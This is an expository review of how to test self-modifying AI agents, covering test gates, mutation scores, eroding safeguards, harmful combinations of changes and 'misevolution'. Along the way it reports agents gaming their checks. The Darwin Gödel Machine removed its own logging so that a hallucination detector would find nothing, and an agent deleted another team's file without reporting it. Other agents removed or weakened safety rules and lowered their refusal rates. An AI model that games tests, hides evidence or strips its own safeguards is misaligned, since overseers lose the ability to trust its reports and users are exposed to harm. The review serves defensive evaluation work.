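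Wang and colleagues tested SAGE against the simple rule on five benchmarks with four current open models, all much stronger than those in the PACE experiments. They kept the number of proposed edits and the token use the same for both. On a mathematics benchmark with DeepSeek-V4, edits accepted by the simple rule broke 36.5% of the tasks already solved, while those accepted by SAGE broke none. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, SAGE had a lower rate of broken tasks in 19 and tied in the other. Its final scores were higher in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. Pairing and the heavier penalty for losses together accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the luck test accounted for the other 2.5.

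A strict gate therefore doesn't have to make the final agent worse. In these experiments, the simple rule accepted so many damaging edits that rejecting them helped the agent more than missing some improvements hurt it. But SAGE's guarantee covers one comparison at a time, and the gate reuses its validation tasks throughout the run. The gate also needs tasks with a clear pass or fail.

All these rules depend on tests that fail when something breaks, and operators can use mutation scores to check whether the tests do. Each rule can also accept a change that removes one safeguard while another still prevents the harm. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines this problem.

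### When individually accepted rules add up

In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.6-Luna worked through AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. In the first quarter of the run, the agent with self-written rules scored 1.7 points higher than the same agent without them. Its advantage shrank each quarter, and in the last quarter it scored 1.6 points lower. By then, its average number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and it was reading two and a half times as much text per turn as the agent without rules.

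All of those rules had passed the gate. The researchers suggest that the growing collection may have crowded out more useful text, or that some rules contradicted others, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The trend could also be due to chance. They had quarter-by-quarter results for five runs, of which three improved and two declined. The probability that at least one of five runs would show a trend this strong by chance is roughly one in ten.

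The system had a second check, which replayed stored cases with all the active rules. It could not have caught this decline because it covered only sessions captured after a failure and detected only drops of at least 0.05 in single cases, whereas the loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. To catch such a loss, an operator could run the agent on a large set of ordinary tasks, once with all its rules and once with none, and send the whole set of rules to a person for review if they no longer help.

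Testing can also catch useless changes. One pointless rule adds only a few words for the agent to read on each task, but seventy may do more harm than the useful rules do good. Each one that reaches an approver also takes time the approver might have needed to review a harmful change.

### What the testing costs

Across the 16 runs, agents with the Self-Healing Harness cost $304 in total, 1.72 times the $177 that the same agents cost without it. Tasks took between 1.7 and about 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for its work to be scored after each turn. Task-completion scores were higher in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that accepted every rule without testing, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the testing.

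Halving the size of an improvement generally quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. In one conservative test that Wu and colleagues analyze, a 10-point improvement needs about 1,800 paired tasks to have an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level, and a 5-point improvement needs about 7,200.

Running only the tests relevant to a given change saves money. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) picks tasks related to each proposed edit. When the gate used fixed or random batches of ten tasks instead, unrelated tasks added so much noise that often no candidate passed. But relevant tasks are poor at revealing damage in areas nobody connected with the change. To limit costs, a gate might use relevant tasks to discard weak proposals early, then run a broad set of protected cases on the few that survive.

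A gate can also become too strict as the agent improves. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a rule under which gains on failed tasks must outweigh the largest loss the gate tolerates on solved ones. If an agent fails 30% of its tasks and the gate tolerates an average change of 5 points on the other 70%, losses on solved tasks could lower the overall score by 3.5 points. Gains on failed tasks must therefore raise it by more than 3.5 points, plus an allowance for measurement error.

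If the agent fails only 5% of its tasks, repairing all of them adds 5 points, while the tolerated loss could remove 4.75. Hardly any change can then pass, even one that breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues show that a gate can avoid this problem by using evidence of what each change breaks, instead of assuming that every change causes the full tolerated loss. But as the agent's score approaches the maximum, the remaining gains shrink, and confirming each one can take more and more effort.

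## Measuring how many faults the tests would catch

A test gate stops a harmful change only if the change makes some test fail. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an automated job in which an agent repairs accounts that do not reconcile. The job's gate checked that debits equaled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the agent could have passed by deleting all the transactions. The prompt told the agent not to delete any, but no test checked whether it had. The job had been shipping for three releases when the fault was discovered.

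As with a human reviewer, how much a pass lowers the chance that a change is harmful depends on the catch rate. Suppose 10% of proposed changes are harmful and the tests never reject a harmless one. If the tests catch 75% of the harmful changes, 2.7% of the changes that pass are harmful. If they catch only 20%, the figure is 8.2%. The approver sees "all tests passed" in both cases. To measure the catch rate, an operator has to run the tests on known faults and count how many they catch, much as planted changes can be used to measure human reviewers.

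### Coverage and mutation score

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. It is easy to measure and shows which code the tests never run, but a test can run a line of code without checking what the line does.

*Lecture 2*, from a university software engineering course, uses as an example a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If *a* < *b*, it returns *a*; otherwise it returns *b*. Two tests, one with the inputs 1 and 2 and the other with 2 and 1, run every line, so coverage is 100%. But if the tests check only that the result is a number, they would still pass if the function returned the larger number.

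Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when the code is wrong. It starts with a program that passes all its tests. A tool then makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault such as a replaced constant, a reversed comparison or a deleted statement. The tests run on every mutant, and a mutant counts as detected if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants detected, excluding those that behave exactly like the original.

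One mutant reverses the comparison in the example, so the function returns the larger number. A test that expects 1 from the inputs 1 and 2 detects this. Another mutant always returns *b*. The same test detects it, but a test with the inputs 2 and 1 does not, because *b* is then the right answer. A third mutant replaces < with ≤. No test can detect this change, because it matters only when the two numbers are equal, and then either one is correct.

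The third mutant is equivalent to the original. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to judge the doubtful ones. Leaving equivalent mutants in the count makes the tests look worse than they are, and throwing out mutants that are not equivalent makes the tests look better than they are.

The method assumes that programmers make small errors, so a faulty program is usually close to a correct one. It also assumes the coupling effect, which means that tests able to detect small faults will also detect larger faults made up of them.

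Both assumptions were meant for human programmers, and the first suits agents less well. HyperAgents made a large edit when it replaced its task agent's whole persona with a checklist and a set of decision rules. The skills in Chen's experiment got worse by losing expert knowledge, which mutants that change one word at a time do not imitate. Mutants that delete a whole instruction or paragraph come closer.

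### How an overall score can hide a weak spot

Suppose an operator makes 200 mutants of an agent's harness. Twenty are equivalent, and the tests detect 135 of the other 180, for a mutation score of 75%. Splitting the mutants by the part of the harness they affect gives a less reassuring result.

| Part of the harness | Mutants, without equivalent ones | Detected | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
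| Permission checks | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| Everything else | 135 | 117 | 87% |
| Whole harness | 180 | 135 | 75% |

Tests that caught the 18 undetected mutants outside the permission checks would raise the overall score to 85% but leave the score for permission checks at 40%. Mutation tools generally make more mutants where there is more code. A permission check may be only a few lines long, so it has little effect on the overall score even if breaking it would do the most damage.

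An approver therefore needs the score for the parts that a change touches. When an agent proposes to edit a permission check, passing these tests is weak evidence that the edit is correct, so the approver should read it carefully. The list of undetected mutants also helps people find missing tests. For example, one of the 27 might treat a missing permission as if the owner had granted it, and someone can write a test for that.

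### Whether the score predicts real faults

Mutants are artificial, so a high score is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs.

Developers who fix a fault usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. Just and colleagues built 480 pairs of test suites from such fixes. The two suites in a pair differed by one test, and only the second detected the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the second suite should also detect more mutants. It did in 362 pairs (75%), while statement coverage rose in only 222 (46%). In 153 of the 258 pairs where coverage stayed the same, the second suite still detected more mutants.

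However, the added tests detected no further mutants for 95 of the faults. Just and colleagues thought stronger or new mutation rules, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type, could help with 32 of these. They saw no suitable rule for the other 63, about one in six of all the faults. A perfect mutation score would not show whether the tests could catch faults of that kind.

The score also rises very little when a test suite gets better at catching a real fault. When coverage did not change, the test that exposed the fault detected only two more mutants on average. In a program with 1,000 mutants, that would add 0.2 percentage points to the score, even if the fault were serious.

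Just and colleagues also found that suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults, but they did not account for the number of tests. A larger suite is likely to detect more mutants and more real faults simply because it has more tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, examined the effect of suite size using 299 real faults in nine C and Java programs. They drew random test suites from large pools of tests and calculated the correlation between mutation score and fault detection, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

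Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but fell to roughly 0.05–0.20 among suites of the same size. Papadakis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which coverage correlated strongly with mutation score, but only weakly once the researchers held suite size fixed.

A fixed-size comparison may understate the value of mutation testing in practice. Developers do not pick tests at random from a pool, and a suite often grows because someone saw an undetected mutant and wrote a test for it. Holding size fixed removes that benefit along with the effect of having more tests.

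Papadakis and colleagues also compared the top-scoring 10% of suites with random suites of the same size. The top-scoring suites were better at detecting 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults, by an average of 11% and 46% respectively. For the remaining faults, they found no statistically clear improvement. This may be because fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault, so the overall score mostly reflects irrelevant mutants.

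There is less evidence from industry. According to Papadakis and colleagues, Ramler and colleagues (2017) found that mutation testing helped improve the tests of a safety-critical industrial system, but that study was based on only two real faults.

A mutation score is more useful for finding missing tests and for comparing two suites run on the same mutants than for estimating a catch rate, so a score of 75% does not mean the tests would catch 75% of harmful changes. A low score is a clear warning because the tests fail to catch even simple faults, but a high score is weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful change.

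### Mutants of prompts, tools, models and context

Much of an agent's behavior comes from parts that are not code. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, extends mutation testing to four of these.

| Part | How the mutant differs from the original |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A word replaced by a synonym, instructions in a different order, irrelevant text added, or an instruction deleted |
| Tools | A tool removed, the list of tools reordered, or a misleading description |
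| Model | A different model of similar ability, or an older or weaker one |
| Context (the material the agent reads for a task) | Part of the text cut off, irrelevant documents added, or passages reordered |

An agent's results vary from run to run, so one different answer does not show that a test has detected a mutant. Bhardwaj runs the original and the mutant several times on each task. A mutant counts as detected if the overall verdict changes, if the success rate changes by at least a chosen amount and the difference is statistically significant, or if the agent's behavior changes in another measurable way, such as which tools it uses.

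This definition is too broad for measuring a gate's catch rate, because it includes mutants that use different tools but that the gate would still accept. Only mutants that the gate would reject should count as caught.

Luck can also inflate the score. If each of 20 tasks has an independent 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists, an exact copy of the agent will count as detected 64% of the time. An operator can check for this by including a few unchanged copies among the mutants. If the tests flag many of these copies, the score is unreliable.

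Some of these mutants may not be faults. Bhardwaj points out that a good agent should work just as well when a synonym replaces one word of its prompt. A test suite may therefore be right to let that mutant pass, but it should catch the deletion of an instruction to ask before sending money. A score that combines the two kinds of mutant is a poor measure of safety, which is another reason to report them separately.

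Testing agents this way is expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that one regression check with 50 scenarios, each run 100 times, costs $25,000–75,000 if a complex run costs $5–15. Mutation testing repeats the runs for every mutant, so even ten runs on each of 50 tasks would mean 90,000 runs for 180 mutants. Bhardwaj proposes using only the most informative 30% of the mutation rules and stopping each comparison once the result is clear. If early stopping halves the number of runs, the two measures together cut the number of runs by 85%, which still leaves 13,500.

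Permission rules, file checks and most tool code are ordinary software, and their tests often don't need to call a model. An operator can therefore mutate this code thoroughly and save the expensive model runs for testing what happens when instructions that prevent serious harm are deleted. Removing safeguards one at a time also shows which ones the agent depends on.

### Whether small faults in agents predict large ones

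*AgentAssay* relies on the coupling effect for its main guarantee. If a test suite has mutation score *τ*, Bhardwaj's theorem gives its chance of detecting a regression as at least

*τ*(1 − e<sup>−*δ*/*δ*₀</sup>),

where *δ* is the size of the regression's effect on behavior and *δ*₀ is the average effect of one mutation. With a score of 75%, the chance is at least 47% for a regression as large as the average mutant and at least 71% for one three times as large.

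The derivation treats a large regression as a series of small mutations of the kinds in the table. It assumes that the tests will detect the regression if they would detect at least one of those mutations alone. But two changes can offset each other. Suppose one proposal removes an agent's instruction to check a customer's identity and also makes the agent better at finding order numbers. Tests that would detect either change alone from a shift in the average success rate may show no difference when the two are combined.

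Small faults can also be harmless until they combine. If two safeguards each prevent the same harm, removing either one alone makes no test fail, and the coupling effect gives no reason to expect the tests to catch the loss of both.

Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has validated the coupling effect at scale for mutants of agents. The experiments in *AgentAssay* cover 7,605 runs with five models, but they do not show whether the effect holds. When they compared ways of detecting regressions, the success rate stayed at 100%, so there was no loss of performance to detect. Tests with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

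An operator could test the assumption with the method Just and colleagues used. Each time a harmful change gets through and someone writes a test that would have caught it, the operator checks whether the new test also detects more mutants. If the new tests rarely do, the mutants are a poor stand-in for the harmful changes this agent makes. A few dozen such cases would be more informative than the theorem.

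### A gate that rejected all 138 faulty operators

*A Self-Improving Agent That Grows Its Own DSL* (Chuang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied mutation testing to a gate for real self-modifications. The agent answers questions about tables of transactions, such as how much a shop's top buyer spent. It writes each answer as a formula in a small programming language. When the language lacks an operator the agent needs, the agent writes one, such as an operator that totals spending by buyer.

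The gate has no correct answers to compare with, so the model writes the operator a second time, separately, and the two versions must agree on every test record. The operator must also obey a rule that follows from operators the agent already trusts. For instance, the totals for all buyers must add up to the total for the whole table.

Chuang and colleagues took 14 operators that the gate had accepted and made every possible single-point change to them. They discarded the changed versions that always gave the same results as the original, which left 138 faulty operators. They tried these on the full gate and on weaker versions of it.

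| Rule for accepting an operator | Faulty operators accepted, out of 138 |
|---|---|
| It runs | 129 |
| It makes the agent's library more compact or reusable | 101 |
| It agrees with a second version that has the same fault | 129 |
| It obeys the rules about totals | 10 |
| Full gate, second version written independently | 0 |
| Full gate, second version has the same fault | 10 |

The first row shows that running without crashing is weak evidence that new code is correct. In the last two rows, the two versions were not independent. When both contained the same mistake, comparing them caught none of the faulty operators, even when a model from a different family wrote the second version. Only the rules about totals stopped most of the faulty operators.

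The gate's zero misses are not very surprising, because the researchers kept a mutant only if it gave a different result from the original on some input. A gate that compares the mutant with a correct second version on similar inputs will find the difference. In ordinary use, the fault is more likely to be a misunderstanding of what the operator should do, and a model that misunderstands the task once may do so again when it writes the second version. The true rate of missed faults could be closer to 10 in 138 than to zero, or worse if the misunderstanding also affects the rules about totals, which the model also writes.

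Chuang and colleagues also built six faulty operators designed to get past the gate, and four succeeded even with an independent second version. Some of the faults swapped totals between buyers, which leaves the grand total unchanged. The swaps did no harm in the original system because no question could look up a particular buyer's total. With an added check that simulated such a lookup, the gate caught all of the swaps when the second version was independent. A tolerable gap in the tests can become dangerous when the agent gains a new ability, so whoever runs the agent should repeat the measurement then.

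An operator could copy this design almost directly for tools that calculate, search or convert data. Most self-modifications, though, do not have answers as exact as a sum. A new persona for a task agent, for example, has no second correct version to compare it with and no rule that its effects must add up.

### Scores that look better than the gate is

To save people from identifying equivalent mutants by hand, *AgentAssay* treats a mutant as equivalent if a set number of runs show no significant difference from the original. Bhardwaj concedes that this can exclude mutants with subtle faults and inflate the score.

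In the extreme case, the operator discards every mutant that the gate accepts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the measured rate of false acceptances is then always zero, however bad the gate is. In the example with permission checks, this would remove all 27 undetected mutants and leave 18 detected out of 18, raising the score from 40% to 100% without anyone writing a test. The operator has to judge whether a mutant is faulty by what the agent is supposed to do, before seeing whether the gate accepts it.

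They made a related mistake themselves when measuring the gates in their catalogue of 69 jobs. The gates reported that they could not run on 84 of 233 mutants, and the measurement left those cases out. Many gates did this whenever a file was empty or malformed, so the count excluded the hardest cases and the remaining results looked perfect. A gate's failure to run on a mutant belongs in the report as a separate result.

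These mutants were altered versions of the agents' work, such as documents, ledgers and code, rather than of the agents themselves. Gates on this work raise the same problem as gates on self-modifications, because in both cases an automatic check decides whether an agent's output is acceptable. The exercise revealed 47 gate defects in code that had passed review. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations to publications on its own list, so an invented citation to any other publication passed unchecked.

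After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates, the gates wrongly accepted none of 171 mechanically damaged files. But the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find the gates' defects, so they froze the gates and tried a new kind, which kept a file's structure and removed its contents. The gates accepted 14 of the 60 faulty files (23.3%), including a data-processing agreement that had all the required headings and nothing under them.

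The researchers had already fixed that fault in another gate, which checked operating manuals, but not in three similar gates. Their first set of mutants could not reveal this because it also deleted the headings, which the gates did check for.

A perfect score may show only that people have fixed every gap in the tests that a particular set of mutants could reveal. An agent that can see the mutants could write tests for exactly those faults. Operators need to keep some kinds of mutant out of the repair process and use new kinds from time to time, because more mutants of the same kind add little.

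The new set of mutants also had errors. The gate appeared to have wrongly accepted 21 of 67 files, but when the researchers examined all 21, they found that seven were not faulty. One rule required that tests contain no fixed waiting times, and emptying the tests had removed the waits, so the gate correctly accepted the result.

### Tests that reject good changes

A mutation score measures how many faults a test suite catches, but not how many good changes it rejects. A suite that fails whenever an agent's prompt differs from the old version would detect every mutant of the prompt, but it would also reject every improvement. Some of this strictness is acceptable in ordinary software tests, because much of a program is supposed to stay the same from one version to the next, but a gate for self-modifications is meant to let some changes through.

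This mistake also occurs in real tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents repair real software and tests check whether the repairs work. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. The first fault makes scores too low and the second makes them too high. An operator who used the benchmark as a test gate could therefore reject a real improvement or accept a change that only helped the agent recall old answers.

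People who write tests may be especially bad at noticing when the tests are too strict. Before building their mutants, Bhardwaj and colleagues read the code of their gates and found four that accepted faulty work and two that rejected good work. The people who wrote the gates had documented three of the four false acceptances as known limitations, but neither of the false rejections. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that people writing a check think about the faults it will miss and usually haven't thought of the correct answers it would reject.

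The remedy is to test the gate on good changes as well as faulty ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues included 62 harmless changes in their first set and 35 in the second, and the gates rejected none. With only 35 cases, the actual rate of false rejections could still be almost 10%. Chuang and colleagues' gate rejected one of 14 correct operators because of a badly stated rule. That result probably understates how often the gate rejects correct operators, since all 14 had passed it before. In normal use, the gate rejected most of the operators the agent drafted, mostly because the second version used programming features that the system did not allow. Those rejections don't show whether the first version was correct.

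For an agent's harness, good test cases could include a reworded instruction with the same meaning, a tool rewritten to run faster, and past changes that have worked well for months. A person should also read some of the gate's ordinary rejections. Otherwise, nobody will notice when the tests reject a good change, because it never reaches the approver and leaves no failure in the logs.

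## Harmful changes that pass the tests, and how far they can be undone

Tests can only detect harm that occurs while they run. Some harmful changes do no damage until something else happens, such as a second change or a switch to another model, so even tests with a high mutation score can miss them.

### Losing one of several safeguards

A safeguard is a rule or check in the harness that prevents a particular harm, and an agent often has more than one against the same harm. *Masked Erosion* examines an assistant that works in AppWorld and keeps notes containing several people's login details. The danger is that it uses one person's login while working for another. The assistant has four written safeguards against this:

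- Owner labels: every note begins with the name of the person it belongs to.
- Login check: the assistant uses a login from its notes only if it matches the requester's own.
- Account check: after logging in, the assistant confirms that the account is the requester's.
- General warning: the assistant must use only the requester's logins and never act on anyone else's account.

The researchers tried all 16 combinations of these safeguards on tasks where the notes contained another person's working login. They counted a combination as protective if the assistant misused that login in at most 5% of runs. With no safeguards, an assistant running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash misused the login in 69% of runs. Owner labels alone brought the rate below 5%, as did the login check alone. The account check and the warning together lowered it to 5.8%, just above the limit.

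The margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would allow a harm. The full set has a margin of two, because deleting both the owner labels and the login check leaves only the weaker pair. If the agent deletes just the owner labels, the margin falls to one, but the misuse rate stays below 1%.

Measuring harm at the gate rarely reveals such a loss. Deletions that left the assistant protected caused new misuse in only 1.6% of runs, so a gate that ran four of these tasks for each change would detect it about 6% of the time.

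### How the gates let safeguards go

The researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, they planted the changes themselves, proposing each round to delete one of the remaining safeguards, chosen at random. The gate compared the agent with and without that safeguard, usually on 40 tasks, about four of which contained the trap. In the other 18 loops, a model rewrote the harness freely.

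In AppWorld, the safeguards had little effect on how many tasks the assistant completed, so most comparisons came down to chance. The simple rule, which keeps any change with a higher score, accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, while a paired test accepted 4%. Under the simple rule, five of six loops ended unprotected, and four of them lost every safeguard. None of the six loops with the paired test ended unprotected.

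A paired test gives much less protection when a safeguard makes the agent fail tasks, because deleting the safeguard is then a real improvement by the gate's measure. The second environment was a simulated operations service where the agent cleared old cache entries and locks. One safeguard told it to ask the owner before deleting anything. With only three steps per task, DeepSeek completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. For DeepSeek and two OpenAI models, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was enough by itself. The paired test let the agent delete this safeguard in 15 of 20 proposals made while all four were in place.

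Larger test batches made this worse because they are better at confirming small gains, including those from dropping a safeguard. In this experiment, the agent had more steps, but the owner failed to reply in 15% of ordinary tasks, so an agent that asked could not finish them. All six loops kept their protection with 20 tasks per batch and lost it with 40. A paired test at the 5% level needs at least five wins if there are no losses. Deleting the safeguard wins an average of 5.4 of the 36 ordinary tasks in a 40-task batch, but only 2.7 of the 18 in a 20-task batch.

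When a model rewrote the harness freely, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often weakened a safeguard's wording. Used one at a time, the rewritten safeguards let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.

An existing optimizer called GEPA kept the rules about logins word for word in all three of its runs, but in two of them it turned the template for notes into an instruction to log in with the stored details. This was harder to spot, because a reviewer who compared only the safety rules would have found no difference. The agent caused no harm with DeepSeek, because the rules overrode the new instruction. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, the two versions misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none in 80 for the original.

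### Harm that appears with a weaker model

In one AppWorld loop, the gate rejected any change that caused new harm on a trap task in its batch. It still accepted three deletions in a row, which left only the login check. The assistant misused logins in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and in 57.5% of runs with Qwen3-30B.

The same thing happened across the loops. Among the final versions that were still protected with DeepSeek, those from gates without a paired test misused logins in 30% of runs with Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.4% for those from the paired test. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner labels. It misused logins in 2 of 200 runs with versions that kept the labels and at least one other safeguard, and in 89 of 200 with versions that lacked the labels. DeepSeek didn't need the labels as long as it had the login check, so the gate did not require both.

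Qwen3-30B completes only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would give it this job. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which can do the tasks, the difference between the two groups was 2.5 points and could be zero. So a lower margin does not always lead to harm, but it does when the next model ignores a rule that the old one followed.

### Freezing the safeguards, or testing without each one

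The simpler remedy is to freeze the safety text. Software resets that text to the previous version before each test, but the agent can still rewrite everything else. In four loops with free rewriting, this kept all the safeguards, and misuse with Qwen3-30B was 1.9%. These versions also completed more ordinary tasks than those from any other group of free-rewriting loops. In the three-step operations tasks, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected and lowered task success by 5 points.

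Freezing works only if the operator knows which text matters. One agent could not edit a safeguard, but it added a tip elsewhere in its harness against "extra profile/account checks", and this tip worked against the safeguard.

The other remedy is to test the changed agent with each safeguard removed in turn, and to accept the change only if the agent stays protected every time. This rule requires a margin of at least two. In AppWorld, none of the six loops under this rule ended unprotected, and misuse with Qwen3-30B was 4%, compared with 48% under the simple rule. The average margin at the end was only 1.33, probably because the gate used 30 runs per safeguard, too few to measure a rate near 5% precisely.

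Four safeguards at 30 runs each require 120 extra runs for one proposed change. In the three-step operations tasks, the rule protected every loop by keeping three of the four safeguards, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was 35 points lower. The rule checks whether a safeguard is present, not how it is worded. In all three loops where a model rewrote text freely under this rule, the gate accepted a weaker login check.

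The study covers two environments, each with one harm and four written safeguards, and most of the deletions were planted. It shows how gates respond to such proposals but does not estimate how often real agents make them. In three other simulations, strong models avoided the harm even without a written rule. In such a case, a gate would accept the rule's deletion whatever tests it ran, and the rule's absence would matter only after a switch to a model that behaves differently.

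A person therefore needs to decide whether to approve deleting or rewording a safeguard, even when every test passes and the score has gone up. The approver can usefully ask for the margin before and after the change.

### Raising the score without doing the task

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with how the gate measures it. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), the predecessor of HyperAgents, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its makers had a detector for hallucinations (statements that a model makes up), which relied on logs of what the agent did. *Masked Erosion* recounts that the agent removed the logging. Without logs to search, the detector would report no hallucinations even if the agent were still making things up.

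The agent could not change the rules for keeping versions or choosing which one to modify next. That restriction did not help, because the agent could change the evidence that a check relied on. A gate can treat a missing log as a failure, but somebody has to think of that in advance.

This behavior is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Current models differ greatly in how often they do it. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports Gray Swan's figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

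| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A test that measured only free space would have passed.

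These were ordinary tasks, not proposals for self-modification, and the rates depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose. So a rate of 4.1% does not mean that 41 of 1,000 proposed changes would be cheats. But a self-modifying agent has the same opportunity to cheat whenever a test gate scores its changes, and a cheat that passes becomes part of the agent. An operator can measure the rate for a particular gate by including tasks with a known shortcut and counting how many proposed changes use it.

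### Changes that are harmful only together

Suppose an agent has a rule that members of an authorized group may use the bank accounts in its memory. One change adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the memory. Each is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. The example comes from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether such combinations arise when nobody is attacking the agent.

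The researchers used established methods to produce changes to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with Qwen3-32B as the model. For each pair of changes, they ran the agent with neither change, with each one alone and with both. They kept only the 1,411 pairs where the original agent was safe, and where each change alone was safe and still let the agent do its task. In 43 of these pairs, the two changes together caused a safety violation. The rate was 14% on a set of banking tasks and 1.5% on a much broader set. Of 716 groups of three changes, 18 were harmful even though every smaller combination was safe.

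The researchers did not set out to estimate how common such failures are in ordinary use, and the failure rate depends heavily on the tasks, as the large difference between the two benchmarks shows. But the result shows that approving changes one at a time, each with a correct test result, can still produce an unsafe agent.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has 50 memory entries, 50 prompts and skills, and 50 tools, adding one tool creates 2,600 new combinations with the other two kinds of part. Retesting the whole agent after each change takes less work, but it covers only the combinations the agent happens to use during the tests. On the banking tasks, one method of this kind left 6 of the 22 failures.

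Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of which parts of the harness might affect one another. When parts linked on the map are used during a task, a monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. This left 2 of the 22 failures. The monitor checked about a third of the agent's actions and added 33 seconds per task. Checking every action left one failure and added 104 seconds. The map relies on another language model to judge which interactions are plausible, so it can miss some.

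This monitor works after approval, when the agent is already in use. A reviewer can catch some of the same problems before approval by looking at a change alongside the other parts it could affect, especially those that give access to data, money or other people's accounts. Bob's access is much easier to notice when the list of bank accounts is on the same page.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

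*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for self-modification that goes wrong in unintended ways. In one experiment, a coding agent did three rounds of software repairs and saved the strategies it learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any saved strategies and 54.4% afterward, although the model's weights had not changed.

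A gate that scored only software repairs could have accepted all of those strategies. The loss shows up only if the protected cases include requests the agent should refuse. Fifty such requests would easily reveal a drop of this size.

The decline can also be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's safety stayed steady for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. The logs showed that it had given a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An operator may reasonably log small memory notes without requiring approval, but then has to rerun the safety tests at regular intervals, even if nobody has approved a change since the last run.

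Reading the change may not help either. In another experiment, an automatic method improved a coding agent's workflow by having it make three independent attempts and pick the best. This change looks harmless, but when a request was harmful, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed attempt, which was often the most harmful. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Shao and colleagues tried some simple repairs. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate. Extra safety training for a model that had become less safe by training itself raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below the original level. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may hold up better. The results are still a reason to compare an agent's safety with that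 of the original agent, because each repair looked successful when compared with the damaged version.

### Whether removing a bad change is enough

Deleting a bad change may not remove its effects from later changes. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through five rounds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. The agent wrote new skills after each round, and the researchers accepted them all. Its success rate rose from 48% after the first round to 62% after the third, then fell to 50% after the fifth, by which point it had 179 skills.

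The researchers identified eight harmful skills and deleted them, but this recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points the agent had lost since its peak. The agent could see the harmful skills when it wrote later ones, and some of these repeated the same bad advice. For example, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a tool for managing versions of code, had led to two more, for merging and rebasing. Both remained after the deletion, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks. Deleting the harmful skills and everything derived from them recovered 6.7 points.

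These figures are imprecise. With 50 tasks and three attempts at each, 1.7 points is two or three attempts out of 150, and the confidence intervals around the success rates are about 30 points wide. The Git example is stronger evidence that the mechanism exists than the percentages are for the size of its effect.

Shang and colleagues go too far when they also conclude that no cleanup can restore the agent to its earlier state. Skills are text files, so an operator who had saved all 105 skills from the third round could reload them and bring back the agent that scored 62%, though it would lose every good skill it had written since. Their result applies to operators who try to keep the good skills and remove only the bad.

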